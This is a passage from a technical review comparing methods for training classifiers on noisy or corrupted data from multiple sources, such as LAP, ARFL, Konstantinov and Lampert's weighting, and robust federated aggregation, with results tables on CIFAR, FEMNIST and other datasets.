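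Film reviews are therefore a weak test of shuffled text. Even a RoBERTa model trained from random weights on the review task alone reached 82.0% accuracy, because words such as "good" and "bad" reveal most of the answer in any order. Capstick and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they shuffled the words of film reviews in four of ten sources. ARFL's corruption of Shakespeare is harsher because shuffling characters breaks up the words.

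## Comparisons of training methods on data from several sources

Konstantinov and Lampert tested source weighting with the help of trusted data, and Capstick and colleagues tested it without such data. In both sets of experiments, the benefit of knowing the source depended heavily on the corruption.

### Weighting sources with a trusted reference set

Solving Konstantinov and Lampert's minimisation problem gives a simple rule for the weight αᵢ of a source with mᵢ examples and discrepancy dᵢ from the reference set:

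αᵢ is proportional to mᵢ × max(0, c − dᵢ)

A source's weight falls linearly as its discrepancy grows and reaches zero at the cut-off c, which rises with the setting λ. Suppose three equally large sources have discrepancies of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and the cut-off is 0.3. The terms c − dᵢ are then 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, so the weights are 60%, 40% and zero. The reference set counts as a source with a discrepancy of zero, so the method can fall back on it when all the other sources are bad. If the reference set can be shared, each source can compute its own discrepancy and send back only that number, without revealing its data.

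In the experiment with animal photographs, Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 55 or all 59 of the untrusted sources. They ran every combination of corruption type, attribute and number of corrupted sources 100 times. All methods used linear classifiers.

A method wins a comparison only when its average error is lower by more than the sum of the two standard deviations across runs. This is a strict rule, because an average over 100 runs is about ten times as precise as a single run. Small but consistent differences in either direction therefore count as ties.

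With 85 attributes and six types of corruption, there are 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources. The weighting method beat training on the reference set alone in 505 of them when ten of the 59 sources were corrupted, and in 325 when 55 were. When all 59 were corrupted, the two tied in all 510. The weighting method's wins over training on all the data equally rose from 115 with ten corrupted sources to 484 with 59. With all 59 corrupted, it lost only one comparison against any method, to one that standardises the features of each source separately.

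### Why medians fail when most sources are bad

Three of the rival methods train a separate classifier on each source and use a median to combine the classifiers. One takes the geometric median of their weights, another the median of each weight separately, and the third the median of their predicted probabilities.

A simplified case shows when the geometric median breaks down. Suppose all good classifiers lie at a point A and all bad ones at a point B, a distance D away. With 29 good and 30 bad classifiers, a point that lies a fraction t of the way from A to B has a total distance to all of them of:

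29tD + 30(1 − t)D = (30 − t)D

This is smallest at t = 1, so the median is the bad classifier. If one bad source became good, the median would jump to the good classifier. Real classifiers are scattered, which makes the change more gradual. Konstantinov and Lampert's method beat the geometric median in 110 of 510 comparisons with 20 bad sources, 338 with 30 and 504 with 50.

A trusted reference set remains reliable however many sources are bad. The weighting method benefits from this data as well as from its weighting rule, so the comparison does not show that weighting would beat medians without trusted data.

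### Differences between the six corruptions

The supplement to Konstantinov and Lampert's paper separates the results by type of corruption. The table gives the number of attributes, out of 85, on which their method did significantly better than training on all the data and than the geometric median. The column headings give the number of bad sources out of 59.

| Corruption | All data, 20 | All data, 30 | All data, 50 | Geometric median, 20 | Geometric median, 30 | Geometric median, 50 |
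|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, class 1 | 82 | 85 | 85 | 19 | 85 | 85 |
| Shuffled labels | 51 | 69 | 82 | 0 | 51 | 80 |
| Shuffled features | 60 | 68 | 77 | 72 | 84 | 85 |
| Blur | 2 | 26 | 66 | 6 | 30 | 85 |
| Dead pixels | 12 | 44 | 74 | 6 | 25 | 85 |
| Swapped colours | 60 | 78 | 84 | 7 | 63 | 84 |

The weighting method has its clearest advantage over training on all the data under single-label flipping, as it does with ten bad sources. Its advantage is smallest with blur, probably because the pretrained network still extracts useful features from many blurred photographs.

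The geometric median does well against 20 sources with shuffled labels but badly against 20 with shuffled features. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on shuffled labels finds no pattern, so its weights end up near zero. Such classifiers pull the median towards zero, which shrinks its weights without changing most of its predictions. A classifier trained on shuffled features has large weights in the wrong places, so it pulls the median in a wrong direction.

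The method's advantage shrinks quickly when only part of each bad source is corrupted. When Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted half the examples in each bad source, the method never did significantly better than training on all the data when the corruption was blur or dead pixels, however many sources were bad. When they corrupted a fifth, it won at most two of 510 comparisons for any number of bad sources. The data were still useful at that level, since the method beat training on the reference set alone in 404 of 510 comparisons even with a fifth of every source corrupted.

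Konstantinov and Lampert also tested the method without corrupting any sources, using positive and negative reviews of 957 Amazon products. They took each product in turn as the target, with 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of each other product as a separate source. The method's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the reference set alone, 31.2% for all the data and 32.9% for the geometric median. Source weighting can therefore help when sources are less relevant to the target but not corrupted, though the gain here is modest.

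### How LAP finds bad sources without trusted data

LAP relies on bad sources having a higher loss in early training, before the network memorises their errors. Every source s starts with a counter Cₛ of zero and full weight. At each training step, the program does the following for a source in the current batch:

1. Add the source's average loss in this batch to its history, which keeps the last H values (25 in most experiments).
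2. Compute the mean of that history, μₛ.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the histories of all the other sources, counting each source in proportion to its current weight.
4. If μₛ is greater than μ + λσ, raise Cₛ by 1. Otherwise, lower it by 1, but never below zero.
5. Multiply the source's contribution to the gradient by 1 − tanh²(0.005 δCₛ).

The default settings are λ = 0.8 and δ = 1. This λ, the "leniency", is unrelated to Konstantinov and Lampert's λ. The function tanh² is almost flat near zero, so a few chance increases in the counter hardly change the weight. With δ = 1, the weight is 0.998 at a count of 10, 0.79 at 100, 0.42 at 200 and 0.07 at 400.

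For example, suppose six good sources have a loss of 1.0 and four bad ones a loss of 2.2. For each bad source, the other nine have a mean loss of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.57, which puts the threshold at 1.85. The bad source's loss is above this, so its counter rises. The threshold for a good source is about 2.0, so its counter stays at zero. As the bad sources lose weight, the mean and spread of the others move towards the values of the good sources. The threshold falls, and a source with a smaller share of errors, which the worst sources had masked, can then exceed it.

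Like the medians, LAP can fail when too many sources are bad. Suppose again that all good sources have one loss and all bad sources have another, and let p be the share of bad sources among the others. If the two losses differ by g, a bad source lies (1 − p)g above the mean of the others, and their standard deviation is g√(p(1 − p)). The bad source crosses the threshold only if:

(1 − p)g > λg√(p(1 − p)), which is the same as p < 1/(1 + λ²)

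With λ = 0.8, the limit is 61%, whatever the size of the gap. Six bad sources out of ten are within the limit, because for each bad source five of the other nine (56%) are also bad, but with seven the share rises to six of nine (67%). Ordinary variation between batches widens the spread and lowers the limit further.

The counter also takes time to build up. A CIFAR-10 source of 5,000 images fills about 39 batches of 128 per epoch. If every batch comes from a single source, as in LAP's main comparison, a counter cannot reach 200 before about the fifth of 25 epochs. Until then, the network trains on the bad sources at more than 40% of full weight. Capstick and colleagues intend this delay, because the network may learn something useful even from an unreliable source early in training.

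### ARFL, Co-teaching, IDPA and RRL

LAP's closest competitor is ARFL, by Li and colleagues, which also evaluates whole sources by their loss. ARFL sets each client's weight by comparing the client's loss with the average loss of the best clients. The next section describes ARFL's federated training procedure.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) applies small-loss selection to individual examples by training two networks at the same time. Each network selects the examples in a batch on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. A single network that chose its own examples could reinforce its own mistakes. Capstick and colleagues used the default setting, which eventually discards 20% of each batch, because they assume the true noise rate is unknown.

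The method called IDPA comes from *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2021). It divides examples into "unconfusing" ones, whose recorded labels are always right, and "confusing" ones, whose labels may be wrong. During training, it uses the model's confidence to estimate the true labels of the confusing examples. The method suits data in which annotators mislabel ambiguous images, a kind of error that the synthetic corruptions do not imitate.

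Robust Representation Learning (RRL) works on both a picture's label and the network's internal description of the picture. In the contrastive part of its training, which needs no labels, the network learns to describe two altered versions of one picture similarly and different pictures differently. According to *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026), RRL does this in a low-dimensional space, where it regularises the geometric arrangement of the images. RRL also searches for each picture's nearest neighbours at every epoch and uses the model's confidence to clean the labels.

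Co-teaching, IDPA and RRL do not use the source of an example.

### LAP's main comparison

Capstick and colleagues split each dataset into ten random sources and fully corrupted four of them for CIFAR-10, two for CIFAR-100 and six for Fashion-MNIST. They trained small convolutional networks on the CIFAR datasets and a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, ten times for each experimental setting. Each batch came from a single source because ARFL requires this. They chose LAP's settings using validation data with single-label flipping, but mostly kept the recommended settings for the other methods.

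The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the changes from the same method's score on the original data, in percentage points.

| Corruption | Standard training | ARFL | IDPA | Co-teaching | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.89 | 61.32 | 64.17 | 67.19 | 67.76 |
| Chunk shuffling | 63.78 (−4.1) | 58.01 (−3.3) | 58.11 (−6.1) | 62.39 (−4.8) | 64.22 (−3.5) |
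| Random labels | 57.47 (−10.4) | 57.71 (−3.6) | 51.02 (−13.2) | 54.35 (−12.8) | 62.74 (−5.0) |
| Label shuffling | 57.48 (−10.4) | 59.38 (−1.9) | 51.71 (−12.5) | 58.66 (−8.5) | 63.06 (−4.7) |
| Single-label flipping | 51.83 (−16.1) | 59.21 (−2.1) | 49.58 (−14.6) | 51.82 (−15.4) | 63.21 (−4.6) |
| Added noise | 57.54 (−10.4) | 51.57 (−9.8) | 53.43 (−10.7) | 57.64 (−9.6) | 59.62 (−8.1) |
| Input replacement | 61.11 (−6.8) | 55.19 (−6.1) | 59.22 (−5.0) | 62.27 (−4.9) | 61.52 (−6.2) |

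The ranking of the methods changes with the type of corruption. LAP leads standard training by 11.4 points under single-label flipping but by only 0.4 under chunk shuffling, which is within the statistical uncertainty of about 0.7. ARFL comes second under flipping and last under added noise. Co-teaching has the highest score under input replacement, though its lead over LAP is also within the uncertainty. Testing only label flipping would make judging sources by their loss look much more useful in general than it is.

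Standard training scores the same under random labels and label shuffling, but 5.6 points lower under single-label flipping. The three corruptions have nearly the same transition matrix, which suggests that the difference comes from the dependence between labels within a batch. LAP's scores under the three differ by less than half a point. LAP may have almost removed the four bad sources, in which case the type of wrong label would hardly matter. A control network trained on the six clean sources alone would test this, but the comparison does not include one.

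LAP helps less with damaged inputs than with wrong labels, for two possible reasons. Pictures with shuffled chunks or added noise can still be useful for training, so removing them helps less. They may also raise a source's loss less clearly than wrong labels do, which would delay the counter.

Co-teaching is at a disadvantage when each batch comes from a single source, because it keeps about 102 of the 128 examples in every batch. It keeps 102 bad examples from a fully corrupted batch and discards 26 good ones from a clean batch. Its selection cannot reduce the overall share of bad examples, however well it ranks them within a batch.

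On CIFAR-100, flipping the labels in only two sources reduced the top-five accuracy of Co-teaching from 61.4% to 25.0% and that of IDPA from 58.6% to 26.6%. Standard training still reached 48.9%. The batch arithmetic explains why Co-teaching doesn't help, but not why it does so much worse than standard training.

LAP's lead over standard training also varies between datasets. The table gives it in percentage points.

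| Corruption | CIFAR-10, 4 bad sources | CIFAR-100, 2 bad sources | Fashion-MNIST, 6 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk shuffling | +0.4 | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| Random labels | +5.3 | +5.4 | +4.4 |
| Label shuffling | +5.6 | +4.0 | +0.3 |
| Single-label flipping | +11.4 | +11.0 | +1.6 |
| Added noise | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.9 |
| Input replacement | +0.4 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

On Fashion-MNIST, LAP helps more against chunk shuffling than against label flipping, the reverse of its results on the other datasets. We can't tell why from the table, because the network type, the images and the number of corrupted sources all differ between Fashion-MNIST and the other datasets. It is also hard to explain why random labels in six sources lowered the score of standard training from 82.9% to 73.5%, while label shuffling lowered it only to 81.3%, since the two have almost identical transition matrices. The scores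 under random labels varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

On CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, the clean-data scores of LAP and standard training have the same average and spread to two decimals, so they may not come from separate runs. This slightly weakens the evidence that LAP does no harm on clean data.

### Final accuracy and the drop from the clean score

LAP has the highest final accuracy under five of the six corruptions on CIFAR-10, but ARFL's accuracy drops least from its own clean score under four of them. Under single-label flipping, ARFL loses 2.1 points and LAP loses 4.6.

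The drop in accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a method, because a method that does poorly on clean data has less accuracy to lose. A classifier that always answers "cat" scores 10% with or without corruption, so its drop is zero. On clean data, ARFL is 6.6 points less accurate than standard training, probably in part because it averages separately trained client models. LAP is more accurate with four flipped sources (63.2%) than ARFL is with none.

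The drop in accuracy is more useful for studying how a method works. ARFL loses little under all three label corruptions but almost ten points under added noise. This suggests that its weighting handled sources with wrong labels well and that its low accuracy under label corruption has another cause. Improving its clean performance without changing the weighting might produce a stronger method.

### Combining LAP with RRL

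Since RRL works on single examples and LAP works on sources, Capstick and colleagues also combined the two. For this test they used a larger network and data augmentation, and mixed the sources within each batch, so these accuracies are not comparable with those above.

| Corruption, 4 of 10 sources | RRL | RRL with LAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Chunk shuffling | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Random labels | 76.0 | 80.3 |
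| Label shuffling | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Single-label flipping | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| Added noise | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| Input replacement | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Using the source of the data still improves a strong method, except under input replacement, where noise replaces the images. Capstick and colleagues call the drop in performance there relatively small, but it is about three times its statistical uncertainty, so it is probably real.

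In another experiment, they varied the severity of single-label flipping. The table gives the percentage difference in accuracy from adding LAP to RRL.

| Bad sources out of 10 | 25% noise rate | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.61 | 2.95 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 5.24 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 3.74 | 11.61 |

At a noise rate of 100%, LAP helps more as the number of bad sources grows. The benefit disappears at 25%, because each bad source still has at least three-quarters of its labels right and LAP reduces its influence while the model can still learn from it. Konstantinov and Lampert found the same pattern with a different method and linear classifiers. Fully corrupted sources, the usual choice in these comparisons, are therefore the most favourable case for source weighting.

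LAP can also lose its advantage when sources are very small. With added noise and ten CIFAR-10 sources in mixed batches, LAP reached 63.6%, compared with 59.9% for standard training. With 1,250 sources of 40 images each, it reached only 59.5%. LAP kept its advantage under the label corruptions.

### Text, heart recordings, human labels and prices

Capstick and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Standard training scored 82.8% on the original reviews and 83.5% when four of the ten sources had shuffled words. When four sources had random labels instead, it scored 65.0%, although only 20% of all the labels were wrong. Co-teaching scored 67.2% with random labels. LAP did best, at 72.0%, but still lost 11 points.

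Capstick and colleagues corrupted the heart recordings from one to eight of the 12 nurses' sources, adding Gaussian noise to imitate electrical interference and flipping labels to imitate human error. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most positive cases with few false alarms. With two bad sources, about 10% of the data was noisy, and LAP and standard training performed about equally. As more sources became noisy, standard training's score fell, while LAP's stayed roughly level. Each bad source had both kinds of damage, so the experiment does not show which of them LAP handled.

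CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators, so its labeling errors are real rather than simulated. Capstick and colleagues used the least accurate set of these labels. They divided the images at random into ten sources and, in up to seven of them, replaced 25% to 100% of the true labels with the human ones. RRL with LAP did better than RRL alone at every level, but its accuracy fell faster than LAP's score on the heart recordings as more sources became noisy. A smaller network without RRL gave a similar pattern. The sources in this test are artificial, because none corresponds to a particular annotator. Some of the human labels are also correct, so fewer than 100% of the labels are wrong in a "100%" source.

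LAP also helped when the task was to predict numbers. On Californian house prices, random labels in four of ten sources raised the mean squared error of standard training from 0.44 to 0.62, while LAP's error was 0.45. LAP also helped on larger image collections. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with random labels in 40 of 100 sources, the right class was among the top five predictions for 46.3% of pictures with standard training and 54.5% with LAP. On ImageNet, with label noise in three of ten sources and input noise in two others, these percentages were 68.1% and 70.6% respectively.

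### Source-aware methods from 2025 and 2026

LAP reduces each source to a single weight, which discards any regularity in the source's errors. Perantoni and Bruzzone (2025), in *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks*, instead give each source its own transition matrix. They work on satellite images, where old digital maps supply cheap but partly outdated labels. They train a classifier on a small clean dataset, use it to predict the classes of each source's images, and build the matrix by counting how these predictions match the recorded labels. They then apply forward correction, using the matrix for each image's source.

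With this correction, a source with random labels has the same loss whatever the model predicts, so it contributes no gradient and needs no separate weighting to remove it. If a source consistently swaps two classes, the correction can still use all its data, whereas LAP would reduce the source's weight because its loss is high. Perantoni and Bruzzone simulated label errors in one and three unreliable sources on two datasets, but did not test damaged inputs.

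A source can have a high loss even when its data are good. *HEDN* (2025), which presents a method for recognising emotions from different people's brain recordings, also scores each source by its loss. It treats the source with the lowest loss as the most reliable and uses it to build typical patterns for each emotion. The source with the highest loss gets additional adversarial training to make its classes easier to separate. This is the opposite of LAP's response, and it makes sense if a source is difficult because one person's signals differ from another's. Capstick and colleagues similarly warn that apparent noise may come from minority groups. Tests cannot reveal this problem if all the sources are alike before they are corrupted.

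Like Konstantinov and Lampert, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use a small trusted dataset in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, but they learn a weight for each example. They train a model and calculate how a slight increase in each weight would have changed the final loss on the trusted data. They then lower the weights of examples that raised this loss, raise the weights of those that reduced it, and repeat. To weight new data, they can learn a rule that computes a weight from an example's features.

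The method was also applied to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. The weighted model was trained on 155,577 human judgments and aimed at science, mathematics and coding questions. Its test loss was 0.578, which was 15% lower than an unweighted model's and compares with 0.619 for the best of the methods that only discard examples. The method worked much less well when it followed the effect of the weights through only one training step at a time.

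Driss and colleagues use two kinds of unreliable data: examples that the chatbot-comparison platform Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and preference labels written by another AI model. These are closer to the problems of real data collection than shuffled labels or Gaussian noise, but they make it harder to tell why the method succeeds, because nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong.

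## Federated learning simulations and deliberate label flipping

Federated training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model for a few epochs on local data and returns the new parameters. The server then averages these, weighting each client by its number of examples. This procedure is called federated averaging, or plain averaging.

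The server cannot inspect individual examples, so it has to treat all of a client's data as reliable or unreliable. Faults also tend to affect whole clients, because all of a client's data may come from one camera, one annotator or one owner. Experimenters therefore usually assign corruption by client.

The same label corruption can simulate an accident or an attack. A faulty app that always records the default answer and a user who deliberately marks every email as harmless both produce a client with only one label. But a faulty client still sends the server the numbers it actually computed, and its errors are usually unrelated to other clients' errors. A hostile client can coordinate with others, choose which labels to change, or send false numbers to the server.

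### How ARFL weights clients

ARFL, one of LAP's rivals in the previous section, asks each selected client for one extra number: the average loss Lᵢ of the current global model on the client's own training data. If client i has mᵢ examples, the server chooses weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise:

Σ αᵢLᵢ + (λ/2) Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ

The first term favours clients with a low loss. The second favours spreading the weight over all the data. Li and colleagues prove that the best weights are:

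αᵢ = (mᵢ/M_p) × max(0, 1 + M_p(L̄_p − Lᵢ)/λ)

p is the number of clients with positive weight, which are always those with the lowest losses. M_p is their total number of examples, and L̄_p is their average loss. As in Konstantinov and Lampert's rule, a client's weight decreases linearly to zero, but it depends on the client's loss instead of the discrepancy.

The table applies the rule to four equally large clients, the last of which has corrupted labels. M is the total number of examples.

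| Client | True loss | Weight, λ = M | Weight, λ = 10M | Weight, λ = M, if client 4 reports a loss of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 27% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33% | 26% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 28% | 26% | 16% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0% | 21% | 38% |

The last column shows why ARFL depends on clients reporting their losses honestly. A client that reports a false loss can go from having no influence to having the most. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

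Suppose all good clients have the same loss, all bad clients share a different loss, and all clients are the same size. With λ = M, the bad clients get zero weight once their loss exceeds the good clients' loss by 1/p, where p is the share of clients that are good. This gap is 1.4 when 30% of clients are bad, 2 when half are, and 3.3 when 70% are.

The rule also reinforces itself. If 70% of clients have shuffled labels from ten equally common classes, and the model learns only how often each label occurs, weighted by client, the good and bad clients' losses differ by 1.5. That is too little to exclude the bad clients, but it reduces their share of the total weight from 70% to 38%. A model trained with these weights is more confident in the correct labels, so the difference grows to 2.5 and the bad clients' share falls to 17%. At the next step, the difference passes 3.3 and the bad clients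 drop out. Real training is slower. In a test where three of ten clients had shuffled labels, their weights reached zero after about 350 rounds.

### ARFL's results

Li and colleagues selected 20 of the 100 CIFAR-10 clients in each round. The FEMNIST handwriting dataset had 1,039 clients, and the dataset of Shakespeare's plays had 71. The researchers corrupted 30% or 50% of the clients and ran every experiment with five random seeds.

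One rival method, RFA, replaces the average with the geometric median. Krum keeps the single client model that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such models. Clustered federated learning (CFL) divides the clients into two groups by the direction of their updates in order to discard the bad group. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Method | Clean | Shuffling, 30% | Shuffling, 50% | Single label, 30% | Single label, 50% | Gaussian noise, 50% |
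|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73.59 | 61.17 | 47.00 | 65.01 | 51.75 | 73.61 |
| RFA | 71.36 | 57.86 | 40.26 | 55.47 | 40.91 | 73.69 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.03 | 59.27 | 52.32 | 60.21 | 47.96 | 73.49 |
| CFL | 71.68 | 52.54 | 50.29 | 52.87 | 51.67 | 55.26 |
| ARFL | 73.42 | 71.68 | 69.66 | 71.78 | 70.25 | 73.29 |

ARFL stays at about 70% under both label corruptions, while plain averaging loses more than 20 points when half of the clients are bad. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even though plain averaging varied by about 7.5 points between seeds.

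Random client selection causes part of the difficulty for the robust aggregation methods. When half of the 100 clients are bad, a random selection of 20 contains a bad majority in about 40% of rounds, compared with fewer than 1% when 30% are bad. A method that uses only the current updates retains nothing from earlier rounds, whereas ARFL keeps each client's last reported loss. Random selection doesn't explain why RFA also did worse than plain averaging with 30% bad clients.

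On FEMNIST, the ranking of Multi-Krum depends on the type of corruption.

| Method | Shuffling, 30% | Shuffling, 50% | Single label, 30% | Single label, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 61.91 | 39.69 | 70.19 | 48.53 |
| RFA | 74.36 | 52.02 | 73.80 | 50.75 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.51 | 42.40 | 78.57 | 67.10 |
| CFL | 81.24 | 36.03 | 81.22 | 65.54 |
| ARFL | 81.60 | 81.35 | 81.87 | 81.30 |

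Multi-Krum ranks last of the five with 30% shuffled clients and third with 50%. Under single-label flipping, it ranks third with 30% and second with 50%, possibly because a client with only one label trains its model to give the same answer to every input. This moves the model's parameters far from those of other clients and makes it easy to reject. Shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so a model trained on them may stay closer to the rest. The evidence for this is weak, because Multi-Krum's accuracy under shuffling varied by more than 20 points between seeds, and CIFAR-10 does not show the same contrast.

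Multi-Krum scored higher on CIFAR-10 when half the clients had images with Gaussian noise (73.5%) than when the clients were clean (67.0%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the spread between seeds was below one point in both cases. RFA also gained more than two points with noise. Li and colleagues do not explain these gains. The clean and noisy runs may have differed in something else, such as pixel scaling, so the results are weak evidence that noisy clients are harmless. The same type of corruption clearly lowered accuracy in the LAP comparison.

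Li and colleagues set ARFL's λ to M in all the runs with corruption and to 10,000M in the clean runs. This gave ARFL an advantage it would not have in practice, because an operator who does not know whether any clients are bad has to choose one value for both situations. At 10,000M, a difference of 1 in the loss changes a client's weight by about 0.01%, so ARFL is almost identical to plain averaging. Its clean score of 73.42% therefore does not show how accurate it would be with the setting that protects against bad clients.

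The choice of λ matters most when clients' data differ. In the ten-client test, where clients had different mixes of classes, accuracy was highest at λ = M. A very small λ gave all the weight to a single client, and a very large one gave weight to the corrupted clients again. A client whose data are correct but difficult also loses weight, and Li and colleagues see no easy way to distinguish it from a corrupted one. When they made the class mixes more uneven, ARFL's learning curve fluctuated and its accuracy fell.

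ARFL also assumes that bad clients do not collude. On FEMNIST, it still scored above 79% when 70% of clients were corrupted independently, but Li and colleagues say it could not handle that many if they all biased their data in the same direction.

### When plain averaging beats robust rules

Most robust aggregation rules are designed for a much stronger opponent than a client with wrong labels. In the standard "Byzantine" model, a bad client can send the server any numbers. Plain averaging offers no protection against this, because one client can move the average anywhere by sending a large enough update.

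*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker attack, in which malicious clients may change any share of their labels but otherwise follow the training procedure exactly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a wrong label can push each class score only by a limited amount, so it can't produce an arbitrarily large update.

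Two distances determine the result. Let ξ be the largest distance between one good client's gradient and the average gradient of all the good clients, and let A be the largest distance between a bad client's gradient and that same average. If a share δ of the clients is bad, the plain mean equals:

(1 − δ) × average of the good gradients + δ × average of the bad gradients

The plain average of all clients' gradients differs from the average of the good gradients by at most δA. Peng and colleagues prove that, after long training, plain averaging leaves an error of order δ²A². The error is the squared size of the gradient on the good clients' data, which would be zero at a perfect solution. Robust rules leave an error of order ρ²ξ², where ρ depends on the rule and on the share of bad clients.

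Plain averaging has the better guarantee when A is no larger than the order of ξ, that is, when bad clients differ from the average about as much as good clients do. Peng and colleagues show that this condition holds for a simple linear classifier when every good client has only one class and no two share a class. A robust rule then cannot distinguish a client with wrong labels from one that is merely unusual, so it may discard the only client with examples of a given class, such as pictures of cats.

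The table compares the guarantees in this case. Trimmed averaging drops the highest and lowest values of every parameter. FABA discards the updates farthest from the mean, and centred clipping shortens updates far from a reference point. The last two columns leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the guarantees worsen but can't be used to predict the size of the errors.

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% bad clients, ξ = 1 | 30% bad clients, ξ = 1 |
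|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed averaging | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Upper limits alone cannot prove one method better than another, because the true error may be far below the limit. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a lower limit of order δ² min(A², ξ²) for any method that does not know which clients are good. Suppose that most of ten clients agree and a few differ. The few may be the bad clients, or they may be good clients with unusual data while the bad clients imitate the majority. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so whatever it does will be wrong in at least one of them. When A is of the order of ξ, plain averaging reaches this lower limit, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

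One of the ten clients in the experiments was malicious and replaced each digit label b with 9 − b, a form of class flipping. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a small network on handwritten digits. LFighter, a defence against label flipping, groups the clients' gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

| Class mixes of the clients | Share of the bad client's labels changed | Plain averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed averaging |
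|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar (β = 5) | 100% | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| Uneven (β = 0.1) | 100% | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| Extremely uneven (β = 0.01) | 0% | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| Extremely uneven (β = 0.01) | 100% | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

Plain averaging wins only in the extremely uneven case. The third row suggests that it wins there because robust rules perform worse when clients differ. Trimmed averaging is already 14 points behind with no wrong labels, because it discards information from good clients. Plain averaging then loses 9.5 points when the labels are flipped, slightly more than any other rule in the table, so its lead doesn't come from being less affected by the bad client.

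In the second row, LFighter beats plain averaging by 11 points. The robust rules can improve as the corruption gets worse. At β = 0.1, FABA scored 90.0% when the bad client changed 60% of its labels and 94.3% when it changed 80%, presumably because the client became easier to recognise.

ARFL's results do not clearly match the theorem's condition. RFA did worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, where the clients were alike, and better on FEMNIST, where they differed. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues corrupted far more clients than Peng and colleagues did. Li and colleagues also averaged whole models after several epochs of local training, whereas Peng and colleagues combined the clients' updates after every training step.

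### Clients with different noise rates

In both sets of simulations, each client is either corrupted or clean. In *FNBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead compared 18 methods when most clients have some wrong labels. They used 100 clients and usually selected ten per round. In the synthetic tests, the noise rate rises evenly from zero for the first client to 40% or 80% for the last, so the average is 20% or 40%. The noise is symmetric flipping, class flipping, or a mixture in which half the clients have one type and half have the other.

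Jiang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10N and its 100-class counterpart, in which about 40% of the human labels are wrong, and Clothing1M, a million shop pictures with labels taken from the surrounding web text. About 39% of the Clothing1M labels are wrong. They call these errors systematic because the way the data were collected produced them.

The table shows seven of the methods. FedNoRo uses each class's losses to divide clients into a clean and a noisy group, and trains the two groups differently. FedELC adds a step that corrects labels. RFL combines typical features of each class from all the clients and uses them as a common reference. The CIFAR columns give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for clients with uneven class mixes (β = 0.5). The last column gives accuracy.

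| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric flipping, up to 80% | CIFAR-10, class flipping, up to 40% | CIFAR-10N, human labels | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.5 | 63.8 | 73.0 | 69.3 |
| Krum | 19.6 | 15.3 | 29.9 | 67.3 |
| RFA | 46.1 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 69.2 |
| Co-teaching | 43.6 | 62.6 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| RFL | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.3 | 71.8 |
| FedNoRo | 57.3 | 72.4 | 81.4 | 70.5 |
| FedELC | 57.7 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 71.6 |

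Krum was the worst of all 18 methods in ten of the 12 synthetic CIFAR-10 settings and second worst in the other two. It keeps one client's model and discards the rest, which is especially wasteful when clients hold data from different classes. RFA was the most reliable of the robust aggregation rules.

RFL's results show that a method's rank on synthetic noise can be a poor guide to its rank on real errors. RFL has the highest accuracy of all the methods on Clothing1M but reaches only 1% to 7% on CIFAR-100 with synthetic noise. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it can't learn good typical features for 100 classes from uneven, noisy clients. Clothing1M has only 14 classes, its clients received random shares of the data, and the network had already trained on ImageNet. The Clothing1M figures are also the best accuracy during training, which hides any later decline, while the CIFAR figures average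 the last ten rounds.

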